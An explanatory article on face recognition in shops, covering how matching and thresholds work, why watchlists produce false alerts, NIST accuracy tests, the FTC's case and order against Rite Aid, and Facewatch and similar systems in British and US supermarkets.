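# Face recognition by shops, venues and marketing companies, and the face databases behind it

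## How a camera picture becomes a match, a customer record or a name

Face recognition is software that compares faces to decide whether they belong to the same person. Shops, stadiums, shopping centres and marketing companies connect it to their cameras to warn them when a suspected thief walks in, count customers, guess their ages, or notice when somebody has come back. The software compares faces on camera with those in watchlists that shops compile, photographs that companies copy from websites automatically and in bulk (scraping), and pictures that people uploaded for other purposes, such as showing them to friends.

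The software follows much the same steps whatever its purpose. Most disputes about it concern the details of those steps: what a company stores, whose faces it searches, and how alike two faces must be before a guard acts.

### From the doorway to the alert

When a supermarket's ceiling camera films a shopper, software first checks whether the picture contains a face and where, without working out whose it is. This step is called face detection. The software then cuts the face out and adjusts it to a standard size and position, which engineers call alignment. Some systems adjust the face more than others. Facebook's DeepFace (2014) fitted each face to a three-dimensional model, while Google's FaceNet (2015) only shifted and scaled a tight crop.

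A neural network then turns the crop into a template (also called an embedding, faceprint or feature vector), the list of numbers that represents the face in every later comparison. The individual numbers have no agreed meaning. In *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a 2024 slide deck, Grother, Ngan and Watson of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology point out that there is no standard for templates and that each vendor keeps its network secret. A shop that upgrades its algorithm therefore has to recompute every template, which gives it a reason to keep the original photographs. Templates are not anonymous either. Liguori (2026) notes in *Benchmarking and Evaluation*, a summary of conference talks, that it is possible to reconstruct a face from one.

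The software then compares the shopper's template with every template in a gallery, the set of faces the company has chosen to search. This is called a one-to-many search. Unlocking a phone is easier because the phone only has to check one claimed identity. A gallery of people whose arrival should trigger an alert is called a watchlist.

Each comparison yields a similarity score. A search has two settings, according to a test report by the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025): how many of the closest faces to return, and the threshold, which is how similar a face must be to be returned at all. An investigator with a single photograph of a suspect may be willing to review the eight closest faces. A shop cannot work this way, because nearly everyone who comes in is not on any list, and the search would still return their closest lookalikes. The shop therefore relies on the threshold,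 which the system's owner chooses. Grother and colleagues warn that the scores are not probabilities. One product's scale runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 100, and a score of 92 does not mean that the match has a 92% chance of being right.

If a score passes the threshold, a guard gets an alert, usually with the two pictures side by side, and has to judge whether they show the same person. The guard may misjudge them. Grother and colleagues cite a 2018 test by P. Jonathon Phillips and others in which accuracy varied widely between people, even among professional face examiners, and shop staff rarely have an examiner's training. An alert is false when the person in the doorway is not the person on the watchlist.

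### How a network learns to make templates

This process works only if the network gives similar numbers for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar numbers for pictures of two different people. FaceNet is a good historical example of how engineers train a network to do this. Later systems use other networks and training formulas for the same purpose.

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained their network on pictures in groups of three: an anchor, a second picture of the same person (the positive), and a picture of somebody else (the negative). The network, written *f*, turns each picture into 128 numbers, which one can read as the coordinates of a point in a space of 128 dimensions. The squared distance between two points is the measure of likeness, and a small distance means a close likeness. Training should bring the anchor closer to the positive than to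 the negative by at least a margin α, which Schroff and colleagues set at 0.2. The quantity that training tries to make small, the triplet loss, is

$$L=\sum_i \Big[\,\lVert f(a_i)-f(p_i)\rVert^2-\lVert f(a_i)-f(n_i)\rVert^2+\alpha\,\Big]_+$$

where *a*, *p* and *n* are the anchor, positive and negative of each group, and the small plus sign means that a result below zero counts as zero. Suppose the two pictures of one person lie 0.5 apart and the stranger lies 0.6 from the anchor. The loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1, and training adjusts the network so as to pull the matching pictures together and push the stranger away. With the stranger at 0.9 the sum would be −0.2, which counts as zero, and training leaves that group alone.

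Most groups of three are this easy, and the network learns nothing from them, so the choice of groups matters. Schroff and colleagues took batches of about 1,800 faces, with about 40 pictures of each chosen person, and searched each batch for strangers who lay close to the anchor. Using the very closest strangers early in training could make the network collapse into giving the same output for every face. Strangers slightly farther away than the positive, but still inside the margin, worked better. The training set held between 100 and 200 million face pictures of about 8 million people, and a training run took 1,000 to 2,000 hours on a cluster of computers.

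A shop does not need any of the training data. The trained network also works on people who were not in the training pictures, so a guard can add a suspected thief to a watchlist with one photograph, without retraining the network.

FaceNet fixes the length of every template at 1, so the squared distance between two templates runs from 0 (identical) to 4 (opposite). Unlike with a similarity score, the software reports a match when the distance falls below the threshold. In a set of example pairs with varying light and pose, a threshold of 1.1 classified every pair correctly. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, then the usual academic test of whether two photographs show the same person, FaceNet was right 99.63% of the time.

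That is about one wrong answer in 270 pairs, a record at the time. It would be useless at a shop door, because with a false-match rate of that order, nearly every innocent visitor would match somebody on a watchlist of 1,000. Grother and colleagues devote a slide to the sales claim "our algorithm is 99.5% accurate" and list what a buyer should ask next, including how big the database was and how many false matches came with that figure.

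### What a small error rate does in a busy shop

A much better system might have a false-match rate of one in a million, meaning that it wrongly reports a match once in every million comparisons between pictures of different people. The software compares a visitor who isn't on the watchlist with each person who is, and each comparison is another chance of error. If *m* is the false-match rate and *N* is the number of people on the watchlist, the formula that NIST (2022) uses reduces to a chance of 1 − (1 − *m*)^*N* that the visitor sets off a false alert. For small rates, this is very nearly *m* times *N*.

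With 1,000 people on the list, about 0.1% of visits by people who aren't on it cause a false alert, so a shop with 10,000 visits a day gets about 10 false alerts a day. With 10,000 people on the list, it gets about 100.

How far a guard can trust an alert also depends on how many listed people turn up. Suppose people on the list make 20 visits a day and the system catches 90% of them, giving 18 true alerts. With the shorter list, 10 of 28 alerts are wrong, or about 36%. With the longer list, 100 of 118 are wrong, or about 85%, although the software is the same. In a shop with few thieves, where listed people made only 2 visits a day, about 85% of alerts would be wrong even with the shorter list.

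The owner can raise the threshold. If that lowered the false-match rate to one in ten million, false alerts would fall to 1 a day and 10 a day. But the system would also miss more people on the list, because some true matches score low. How many more it would miss depends on the software and the cameras.

The calculation uses a round number rather than a measurement of any shop's system. It also assumes that a search is *N* separate comparisons, which isn't true of some algorithms. NIST gives an example of one algorithm whose false alerts grow in proportion to the length of the list, as the formula predicts, and another whose false alerts do not. With the second kind, a list ten times as long may not produce ten times as many false alerts. A buyer would have to test the software to find out how it behaves.

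The risk also depends on who is on the watchlist, since people of the same sex, age and origin are easier to confuse. NIST's full formula therefore takes each visitor's demographic group and adds up the risk of a false match with every group on the list. Suppose two people from the same group falsely match in ten of every million comparisons, and 500 of the 1,000 people on the watchlist belong to that group. On each visit, an innocent person from that group then has a 0.5% chance of a false alert from those 500 entries alone, five times the figure above.

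### Test photographs and shop cameras

NIST runs the best-known independent tests, in which it tries developers' algorithms on photographs it keeps private. The algorithms have improved quickly. Grother and colleagues report results for Rank One Computing, a Denver company, in searches of a gallery of 1.6 million people with the false-alarm rate held at 1%. The company's 2018 algorithm missed 31% of the people it should have found, and its 2023 algorithm missed fewer than 0.3%. They also tested algorithms on two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the pictures, and two from 2021 and 2022 matched them strongly.

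The largest of these tests searches police mugshots of 12 million people. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, an undated page by a vendor that took part, gives a best miss rate of 0.12%, with false alarms in 0.3% of searches. The ranking has since changed. According to Biometric Update's *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N*, an algorithm from the developer QazSmartVision, submitted at the end of 2024, still had the lowest miss rate in several categories in mid-February 2026. In August IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced first place in every mugshot category, including the 12-million search. It also came first in matching visa photographs to pictures taken at the border, with over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry.

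Compared with these results, the shop example's rate of one false match in a million comparisons looks pessimistic. A false alarm in 0.3% of searches through 12 million faces is roughly one false match in four billion comparisons. Some of the remaining false matches are not really the software's fault. In a June 2026 talk, Grother traced high scores between supposedly different people in the mugshot gallery to twins, siblings, and people whom the police had each filed under two identities.

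But a mugshot is close to an ideal photograph, because the subject faces the lens, the light is decent, and an officer can retake the picture. NIST tied the low error rates to these conditions in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) and expected higher error rates elsewhere. NIST's *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* describes people in surveillance footage as uncooperative and mostly unaware of the cameras. The camera hangs high and captures the tops of heads. Faces are turned away, small and blurred by movement, and the recorder compresses the footage to save space. All this makes the software miss people. Blur and low resolution can also make strangers look alike, which leads to more false alerts. Video has the advantage of offering many frames, and good software picks the best.

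NIST tested this too. Its 2024 round, which NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) describes, used footage with crowds, steep camera angles and heavy compression, and the announced uses included examining convenience-store video after a crime. Eleven developers sent in 31 algorithms. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, set the best results beside those of 2015 on the same footage:

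| Scene | People in gallery | Length of footage | False alarms | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 18 minutes | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 48 minutes | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 hours | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 133 hours | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 48 hours | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 12 hours | 100 | 62% | 20% |

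The gains are large, and a shop that can put a camera at a narrow entrance, where people walk towards it one by one, has conditions similar to those at the boarding gate. Other shops' results may be closer to those from the sports arena. To miss only 3% of the people it was looking for there, the best algorithm needed a threshold loose enough to let through 200 false alarms, with a gallery of just 480. These are also the best results in each scene. Hom and colleagues stress how much the choice of algorithm matters, and a shop uses only the product it has bought. The test galleries mostly held still photographs, but a shop's watchlist may hold a frame from its own ceiling camera, in which case both pictures in the comparison are poor.

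Grother and colleagues report that false matches are more common among women, people of Asian and African origin, the very young and the old, with elderly Asian women among the worst affected. The false-match rate can be a thousand times higher in the worst-affected group than in the least affected, while the rate of missed matches differs only about threefold.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that the two gaps have different causes. Misses come largely from photography: too little light on dark skin, too much on fair skin, or a camera at the wrong height for very tall or short people. A shop can do something about these problems. False matches between lookalikes happen even with excellent photographs, and one cause is a training set with too few people from the affected group. Some Chinese-developed algorithms have their lowest false-match rates on East Asian faces, which fits that explanation.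 Better lighting won't fix this, so the shop has to buy a better-trained algorithm, or set the threshold to suit the group with the most false matches and accept more misses overall.

Grother and colleagues list watchlists among the uses most affected by false matches, because most searches are of people who are not on the list. They cite a Michigan teenager whom a skating rink ejected after a false match. They also note that some developers have worked on the gap. IDEMIA Public Security says its 2026 algorithm is in the top tier for fairness in false alarms, but its announcement does not give the size of the remaining differences.

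### A count, an estimate, a code and a name

A business can get more from a camera than a watchlist alert. Grother and colleagues complain that press reports confuse face "analysis", which describes a face, with face "recognition", which determines whose face it is. Companies' own descriptions are often no clearer, so it helps to distinguish four outputs.

To count customers, the software only needs to detect faces and track each one from frame to frame, so that it doesn't count a lingering customer repeatedly. The company can delete the pictures immediately and keep only the count.

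Demographic estimates come from a second model, trained on faces labelled with age or sex. There is still no gallery and no search for a match. Grother and colleagues mention uses such as advertising screens that change with the viewer's age, and age statistics for places such as cinemas. The estimates depend heavily on picture quality. In NIST's tests, one algorithm judged 17-year-old East African men to be 25 or older in 2% of cases with good application photographs, and in 43% with photographs from a border desk. The newest algorithms do better. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* gives 1.7% as the lowest error of this kind in the May 2026 results. However, a shop camera is unlikely to take better pictures than the one at the border desk.

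To recognize returning visitors by a code number, the company has to store templates. The software compares each new face with those of earlier visitors. If it finds a match, it adds the visit to the existing code number; otherwise it creates a new one. This is much like what Schroff and colleagues call clustering, which means finding the pictures in a collection that show the same person, without needing to know who that is. The resulting file contains no name, but it records one particular person's visits, with dates, times and perhaps an estimated age.

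These systems are prone to false matches because they compare each visitor with everyone who has ever come in. With 100,000 past visitors on file and one false match per million comparisons, the software would mistake nearly a tenth of newcomers for somebody else. Nobody would notice, because a match doesn't send a guard over to the customer.

To put a name to a face template, the company needs only one link between the template and something that already has a name on it, such as a loyalty card used at the till, a card payment, a booking or a captioned photograph on the web. If a customer visits anonymously for a year and then signs up for a discount, the company can attach their name to the whole year of visits, provided it kept the templates and joins the records. A company with a gallery of captioned photographs from the web can name customers who have never signed up for anything.

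### Notice, consent and proportionality

The law tends to treat these outputs differently, and much depends on whether a system produces biometric data, meaning data derived from the body that can single out a person (the exact definition varies by country). Three ideas recur in the decisions of regulators and courts. Notice means that people can find out about the system before it scans them, for instance from a sign at the door, though a sign that mentions only "cameras" may not be enough. Consent means that they agree to be scanned. Some laws let a company infer agreement from a customer walking past the sign. Others require express consent, given by a deliberate act such as ticking a box, which is hard to get from everyone who enters a shop, especially thieves. Proportionality means that the benefit justifies the intrusion and that something milder, such as more staff or locked cabinets,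 would not have worked. The number of people scanned matters as much as the number caught, so an assessment of the shop in the example above would have to consider that it takes the faceprints of 10,000 visitors a day to find 18.

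## Rite Aid: a pharmacy chain's watchlist and its false alerts

Rite Aid, once one of the biggest pharmacy chains in the United States, ran a face recognition watchlist in hundreds of shops from October 2012 to July 2020, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*. The most detailed account is a complaint that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, filed in federal court in December 2023. The FTC (2023) quotes Rite Aid's internal presentations, alert records and messages to its vendors, but the complaint presents only one side's case. Rite Aid settled without admitting the allegations, so no court tested them.

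### Getting onto the list

Rite Aid used software from two vendors, one after the other. The watchlist held "persons of interest", such as people staff believed had stolen or tried to steal from a shop, and people named in police lookout notices. Each entry had a picture and, where staff knew them, a name, a year of birth and a note of what the person had allegedly done.

The watchlist pictures came from security cameras, the face recognition cameras, employees' phones and, occasionally, the police or the news. Some employees photographed a driving licence or a video monitor showing the suspect. Rite Aid trained shop security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people. The company generally kept the pictures indefinitely.

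When the software found a match, it sent an alert to employees' work phones with the two pictures and an instruction. For most entries, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant staff should go up to the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. Other instructions were to watch the person while offering customer service, escort a pharmacy patient to the counter, or call 911 at once. The alerts generally left out the similarity score, so employees could not tell a strong match from one that barely passed the threshold.

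Staff were supposed to call out the name on the watchlist entry before asking anyone to leave. By July 2020 most entries had no name, and employees recorded thousands of cases in which they had asked someone to leave because of a nameless entry. When an alert came with instructions only to observe a customer or offer service, employees recorded asking the customer to leave more often than they recorded observing them.

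The FTC alleges that employees acting on false alerts followed customers, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their children or employers, and called the police. Some customers could not buy their medicines. In one shop, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother then missed work because the child was so distraught. In another, they called the police on a Black woman and asked her to leave, although employees described the person in the watchlist picture as "a white lady with blonde hair".

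### One picture, a thousand alerts

Nobody knows what share of Rite Aid's alerts were false, because the company did not keep track. Employees marked thousands as false between December 2019 and July 2020, but they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts in that period. The FTC therefore relied partly on where alerts occurred. In the same months, the software produced over 5,000 alerts in shops more than 100 miles from the shop that had created the watchlist entry. Some of these may have been correct, since people travel. Stronger evidence comes from more than 2,000 alerts that occurred so close in time to a distant alert for the same entry that one person could not plausibly have caused both.

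A few watchlist entries caused a large share of the trouble. Staff in the Bronx, New York, added a picture on 16 May 2020, and by July it had produced over 1,000 alerts. That was nearly 5% of all the chain's alerts in that time, which implies a total of more than 20,000 in about two months. Over 99% of the alerts for the Bronx entry came from shops in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of them, and it was always "Bad Match". Another entry produced over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 shops.

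At Rite Aid, some watchlist entries were more likely than others to match strangers, contrary to the usual assumption in estimates of false alerts. A single bad entry could match people all over the country. A company could reduce these false alerts by searching for each entry only in nearby shops. This would have prevented nearly all of the Bronx entry's false alerts and missed few real matches, since a shoplifter from the Bronx is unlikely to steal next in Los Angeles. Rite Aid had reason to consider this limit, because its employees had complained about alerts for distant entries.

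### What Rite Aid failed to do

Rite Aid required watchlist pictures to have even lighting and a neutral expression, with both ears visible and no glasses. The first vendor had warned that an entry without a good photograph was "not useful". Staff regularly added dark, blurry or half-hidden faces anyway. One employee told a vendor that most pictures from the face recognition cameras were inadequate, because the cameras did not adjust to changes in daylight and many of the incidents happened at night. An executive complained to the vendor that an entry with an instruction to contact the police had caused "dozens of false alerts" on the day it was added.

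Rite Aid did not ask either vendor for test results. The first vendor disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification in its contract, and the second warned in its alerts that they showed only a "PROBABLE match". Rite Aid tried the first system in a few shops before expanding it and could easily have counted the false alerts there, but did not. An internal presentation in favour of expansion listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

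Rite Aid's first face recognition system could not record whether an alert was right. The second let employees record this, and company policy required them to, but Rite Aid did not enforce the policy, so watchlist entries stayed active after hundreds of false alerts. The only check left was the judgment of employees, whom Rite Aid did little to prepare. The official training lasted one or two hours and mainly covered how to use the website and app and add new entries. The FTC found no training in how to compare two faces.

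Customers could not act as a check either, because Rite Aid did not tell them about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it to customers or journalists. Someone thrown out of a shop by mistake might never learn that software had flagged them.

### Who faced the most scrutiny

About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in areas where another group was. Shops in those areas were therefore roughly six times as likely to have the system as shops elsewhere. Rite Aid had given priority to what it called "urban" areas and to shops along public transport routes, and the FTC alleges that it never considered how this would affect ethnic minorities. Even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone, the choice of shops would have exposed Black, Asian and Latino customers to more false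 alerts.

The software was probably less accurate for some groups than for others. Alerts were significantly more likely to have low similarity scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in mostly White areas. The same was true of alerts for entries with typically female names. Low-scoring alerts were more often false. The FTC said directly in its press release that the technology was more likely to generate false positives in shops in Black and Asian communities.

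This evidence is indirect because it compares neighbourhoods rather than individual customers, and scores rather than confirmed mistakes. The complaint gives no false-alert rate for any group, and it does not separate the effects of the algorithm, poor cameras and the make-up of the watchlist. A more exact comparison would have required records that Rite Aid did not keep. The pattern is still consistent with NIST's laboratory findings on women and on people of Asian and African origin.

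### An unfair practice

The United States has no national face recognition law, so the FTC relied on section 5 of the FTC Act, a general consumer law that forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

The injuries were the searches, public accusations, lost purchases and risk of wrongful arrest. Customers could hardly avoid a system that Rite Aid was hiding from them. The argument about benefits is the least developed part of the complaint. The FTC states in one sentence that the benefits did not outweigh the harm, without estimating how much theft the system had prevented.

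The FTC charged Rite Aid with failing to take reasonable steps against the risks of false alerts. It did not argue that scanning every customer is unlawful in itself, or that a shop needs consent. Under this theory, a shop with an accurate and carefully run system could scan just as many people and have a good defence. In a separate data security charge, the FTC alleged that Rite Aid, which had been under an FTC order to protect personal information since 2010, had failed to vet its outside suppliers properly.

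Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with the face recognition allegations. It described the system as a pilot in a limited number of shops, and said it had stopped using the system more than three years earlier, before the FTC's investigation began. That timing fits the FTC's account, in which Rite Aid stopped only after learning that press coverage was imminent. The description of the system as a pilot is harder to accept, because it ran for over seven years and sent alerts for a single watchlist entry to more than 130 shops.

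### The order, and the end of the chain

The FTC's final *Decision and Order*, issued on 5 March 2024, bars Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition or face analysis for security or surveillance in its shops, pharmacies or online stores. "Surveillance" includes tracking people's location or behaviour without their express consent, so the ban also covers tracking customers for marketing without that consent.

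Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the pictures and videos it had used or collected for the system, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them. The wording covers templates and any software trained on the pictures. The FTC had used this remedy before, against the photo app Ever. Rite Aid also had to identify the outside companies that had received the material and instruct them to delete it. This duty did not cover government bodies, so a police force could keep a picture that Rite Aid had sent it.

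After the five years, Rite Aid could use such a system again only under certain conditions. It would have to test the system before use and then every year, in conditions like those in its shops and with volunteers who had given express consent. The tests would have to measure whether errors differed by race, sex, age or disability. Rite Aid would also have to record whether each alert was wrong and what employees did about it. Each watchlist entry would need a reasonable basis. Every month, staff would have to remove pictures that had led to two or more false alerts or fell below a written quality standard, a rule that would soon have removed the Bronx entry.

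The order would also require Rite Aid to put up signs that are hard to miss and to tell people in writing when it added them to the list or took action that harmed them because of an alert, with exceptions for safety and for the nature of the incident. It would have to investigate complaints and give its findings within 30 days of acknowledging them. It could generally keep biometric data for no more than five years, and for less if it no longer needed them. Rite Aid would have to stop using the system if it could not show with scientific evidence that the system was likely to be accurate.

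Rite Aid closed before it could meet these conditions. Bacon (2025), in *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*, reported that the last 89 shops closed in October 2025. The company's second bankruptcy plan took effect on 31 December, according to New Rite Aid's *Notice of (I) Entry of Order*. The FTC's order remained in force after the closures. It runs for at least 20 years and also binds the company's "successors and assigns". In January 2026 the agency's case page, *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, still described the ban in the present tense.

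The order does not specify whether someone who buys only Rite Aid's name and customer list counts as a successor. In December 2025 the company asked the bankruptcy court to approve the sale of its trademarks, website names and customer loyalty data for $7.8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rite Aid Seeks Nod on $7.8 Million Intellectual Property Sale* (2025). The proposed buyer was Rite Aid LLC, also known as PMDLabs. The sales listing, Hilco Global's *Rite Aid® Intellectual Property Acquisition Opportunity*, offered 10.9 million customer profiles with email addresses and mentioned no face data. Because Rite Aid's shops have closed, the ban now has little practical effect.

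### Grocery Outlet in 2026

The order never applied to other retailers, although section 5 of the FTC Act does. The order's conditions are still a useful guide to what the FTC considered careful practice, and they can be compared with a system in the San Francisco Bay Area, where at least six Grocery Outlet supermarkets were scanning customers' faces by July 2026. Biometric Update's *Grocery Outlet stores deploy SAFR facial recognition to ID suspected shoplifters* describes signs at shops in Pleasant Hill, Concord and four districts of San Francisco. Independent operators run the chain's shops, and neither they nor the company has explained who decided to install the system.

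The product, SAFR Guard, comes from a subsidiary of the software company RealNetworks. The camera makes a template of each face and compares it with a watchlist stored on the camera. A possible match goes through a further check before the shop gets an alert. Shops send SAFR pictures and descriptions of incidents, and SAFR reviews them before adding anyone to the list. SAFR may also share entries about violence or high-value thefts with other participating retailers in the same area.

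This improves on Rite Aid's practice in several respects. Somebody outside the shop reviews each entry, so employees cannot fill the list unchecked. Sharing entries only within an area should also prevent coast-to-coast false alerts like those the Bronx picture caused. SAFR keeps pictures and incident details of listed people for up to 12 months, well within the order's five-year limit, though it can keep some face recognition records longer if it decides this is necessary.

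The signs would be less likely to pass. SAFR requires them, but reports from the shops described some as small or difficult to read, and some customers walked in without noticing them. Biometric Update gives no test results or false-alert figures, so we cannot judge whether the system would meet the order's most important condition, accuracy. The extra check should catch some false matches, but it would not help a person who was matched correctly and should never have been on the list, for example because an employee mistook an innocent act for theft. SAFR's reviewers depend on the shop's own pictures and description of what happened. Critics have asked how a person can challenge such an entry. The order's rules on written notice and complaints were meant to make that possible.

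SAFR says that if a customer matches nobody, their template disappears within one second. But its privacy policy allows it to keep encrypted pictures of such customers for up to 30 days, and anyone with access to a usable picture can compute a new template from it.

### FaceFirst's promise about marketing

Stored pictures of ordinary shoppers could be useful for marketing as well as security. In 2018 Peter Trepp, chief executive of the security vendor FaceFirst, told BuzzFeed News that his company's product was "not about tracking unknown people or using that data or marketing that data". According to Biometric Update's *FaceFirst facial recognition coming to thousands of U.S. retail locations*, Trepp said that hundreds of retail locations were using the software and thousands soon would be. He also said it had cut theft in customers' shops by as much as 30%, which is the vendor's own figure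 for its best results.

The limit on marketing had little outside enforcement. Trepp acknowledged that customers had not consented, and at the time only Illinois required retailers to get consent. He also said that shops set their own policies, and that a common one was to offer a shoplifter a choice between joining the shop's database and facing criminal charges.

The software's one safeguard was that every 14 days it automatically deleted pictures that matched nobody. This would make it hard to build a long history of a customer's visits, but two weeks is long enough to recognise somebody who shops every week.

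The FTC could have acted against a company that deceived its customers. But the assurance came from FaceFirst, so a shop that had made no such promise itself would not have broken one by using customers' faces for marketing. The agency could still have called the practice unfair, as it did with Rite Aid, but it would have had to show substantial injury. That is harder to show when a customer gets an unwanted advertisement than when a guard searches an 11-year-old.

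## Facewatch: a watchlist shared between British shops

Rite Aid compiled a watchlist for its own shops. In Britain, a company called Facewatch runs one for many retailers, including the supermarket chain Sainsbury's and the discount chains B&M and Home Bargains. A report from one shop can therefore lead other companies' shops to turn a person away, even if the person has never visited them.

### One entry, from report to removal

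Suppose a supermarket employee sees a man put a bottle of whisky in his coat and leave without paying. To have him added to the watchlist, the shop must send Facewatch a report with a formal witness statement, according to the company's privacy notice, *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*. The report must show that an offence took place and that there are reasonable grounds to suspect this man. Facewatch reviews every report on both points before it lists anyone as a "subject of interest".

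The shop needs reasonable suspicion, not a conviction or a charge. The notice describes no chance for the man to give his side before other shops start looking for him.

Facewatch decides which shops receive each entry. In 2022 it shared entries with subscribers up to 8 miles away in London and up to 46 miles away in rural areas, Biometric Update reported. An 8-mile radius around a shop in central London covers most of the inner city, but a similar limit would have prevented most of Rite Aid's coast-to-coast false alerts.

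Each of the other shops can browse only the people it reported itself and does not get a copy of the list. When the man walks into one of these shops, the camera sends his picture to Facewatch's server, where software makes a template and compares it with those on the watchlist. Amazon's face recognition service provides a second check. Facewatch sends the shop an alert only if the similarity is at least 99% or one of its analysts thinks the faces match. The alert includes pictures, the type of offence, any warning about violence and a "percentage of certainty". That name is misleading if the number is just the similarity score.

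The privacy notice is inconsistent about human checks. According to one passage, an alert can go out on similarity alone, but according to another, a trained Facewatch employee checks every alert. In either case, the shop's staff make the final check. If they click "no match", the alert disappears from their screen. If they agree with it, they follow their employer's procedure, which can mean doing nothing or asking the person to leave.

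Facewatch keeps the entry for up to 12 months after the man's last recorded incident, or two years if an incident involved a weapon, bodily harm or a threat of either. A new report restarts this period. Facewatch removes an incident earlier if the authorities find that no crime took place, drop the case or acquit him, but this only helps someone whose case reaches the authorities.

The company also uses automatic age estimation to avoid listing people under 18 or over 79, unless they pose a threat to safety. Such software can badly misjudge the age of 17-year-olds in poor pictures, so it will presumably mistake some of them for adults.

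### Other shoppers, and who answers for the data

To find the man, Facewatch has to make a template of everybody who comes in. It immediately deletes templates that match nobody, but keeps pictures of the faces for up to seven days, half as long as FaceFirst did in 2018, so that a shop that discovers a theft later can still report the person. Facewatch says nobody can use its system to track where a shopper has been, but during those seven days only its policy stops it from using the pictures to look for the same face in several shops.

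Signs at the door tell shoppers about the system, but Facewatch does not ask for their consent. UK data protection law, which derives from European Union law, lets a company use personal data without consent for a "legitimate interest" if the person's rights do not outweigh it. Biometric data and data about alleged crimes need a further justification, for which Facewatch relies on a substantial public interest in preventing crime.

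Facewatch calls itself the data controller for the watchlist, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use the data and is legally responsible for it. Facewatch says on its website that this benefits shops, which "don't have to worry about the responsibility" of deciding what to share. That is only partly true, because under guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, a shop that installs face recognition must be able to show that the technology is necessary and must assess the risks. The shop's employees also write the reports that put people on the list, and they are the ones who confront people.

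### Sainsbury's and the growth of 2026

Biometric Update, citing the New York Times, reported that the network had nearly 400 shops in 2023, but in July 2026 *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026) mentioned only "more than 100". The true number is probably well above 100, since Sainsbury's alone had the system in 55 shops by then.

Sainsbury's first tried Facewatch in Sydenham, in south London, and Oldfield Park, in Bath. According to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026), it planned to add the system to up to 150 more shops before Christmas, bringing the total from 55 to about 200.

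The company's evidence consists of two figures, which Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected* repeats. In the trials, theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour fell by 46%, and 92% of identified offenders did not return. (SC Media's *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026) gives the second figure as 90%.)

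The 46% figure combines thefts with abuse of staff, so it does not show how much theft fell or how much money Sainsbury's saved. If it comes from the two original trial shops, a few prolific thieves or an extra guard could have changed it a lot. Retail Gazette gives no comparison with similar shops that had no cameras. We also do not know whether thieves stopped stealing or moved to other shops.

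The 92% figure is even harder to interpret. If Sainsbury's relies on the cameras to count returns, a thief who comes back with his face covered is counted as having stayed away. Some offenders would also have stayed away even without the cameras.

There is little other evidence on savings. In 2023 one operator of 23 shops credited Facewatch with saving it £50,000 since 2020, according to Biometric Update. That is well under £1,000 per shop per year, and it is unclear whether the operator had deducted the cost of the service.

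Facewatch also claims an accuracy of 99.98%, and it sent more than 50,000 alerts in March 2026, according to Retail Systems' *Retailers’ AI facial recognition technology ‘falsely accusing’ shoppers of theft*. If 99.98% is the share of alerts that are right, about 10 of that month's alerts were wrong. If it is the share of all scanned faces that the software handles correctly, the software makes 200 mistakes in every million scans, and a much larger share of the alerts could be wrong. Either way, the figure probably doesn't count people whom a shop should never have reported as errors, because the software matched their faces correctly.

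### Alerts to the police, and Tesco's recordings

In July 2026 Facewatch announced a product that would alert the police as well as the shop when "the most serious offenders" trigger a match. Stan reports that Facewatch planned to launch it in the autumn, and that its chief executive, Nick Fisher, gave an average alert time of four seconds. This could help if a violent offender has just walked in. But a shop employee can hardly open an alert and compare the faces in four seconds, so the police might be alerted to a match that the shop then rejects. Facewatch itself would have to do any human check before the police receive the alert, and do it very quickly.

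By late November Facewatch was introducing Facewatch Live, software that can send people's photographs to the police without their knowledge, according to *TechRadar* (2026), a comment by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch on an article by the news site of that name. The group does not explain how this relates to the four-second alert. Its director, Silkie Carlo, expects police to search thousands of retailers' photographs for faces that resemble grainy CCTV images. She cited an ICO investigation of a similar system at London's Metropolitan Police, in which the regulator found that officers had used the system without authorisation and unlawfully shared three children's personal information.

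Tesco, Britain's largest supermarket chain, is taking a different approach. On 30 November, the Romanian news report *Unul dintre cele mai mari lanțuri de supermarketuri din lume ia o* (Jucan, 2026) said that Tesco would extend its crime-reporting software to all 3,000 of its British shops. Big Brother Watch's *Daily Mail* (2026) identifies the software as Auror, a platform for recording and analysing retail crime, and adds that Tesco will use "retrospective" face recognition. This means an investigator starts with an incident and searches recorded footage for the suspect's face, for example to find out whether the same person stole from several shops.

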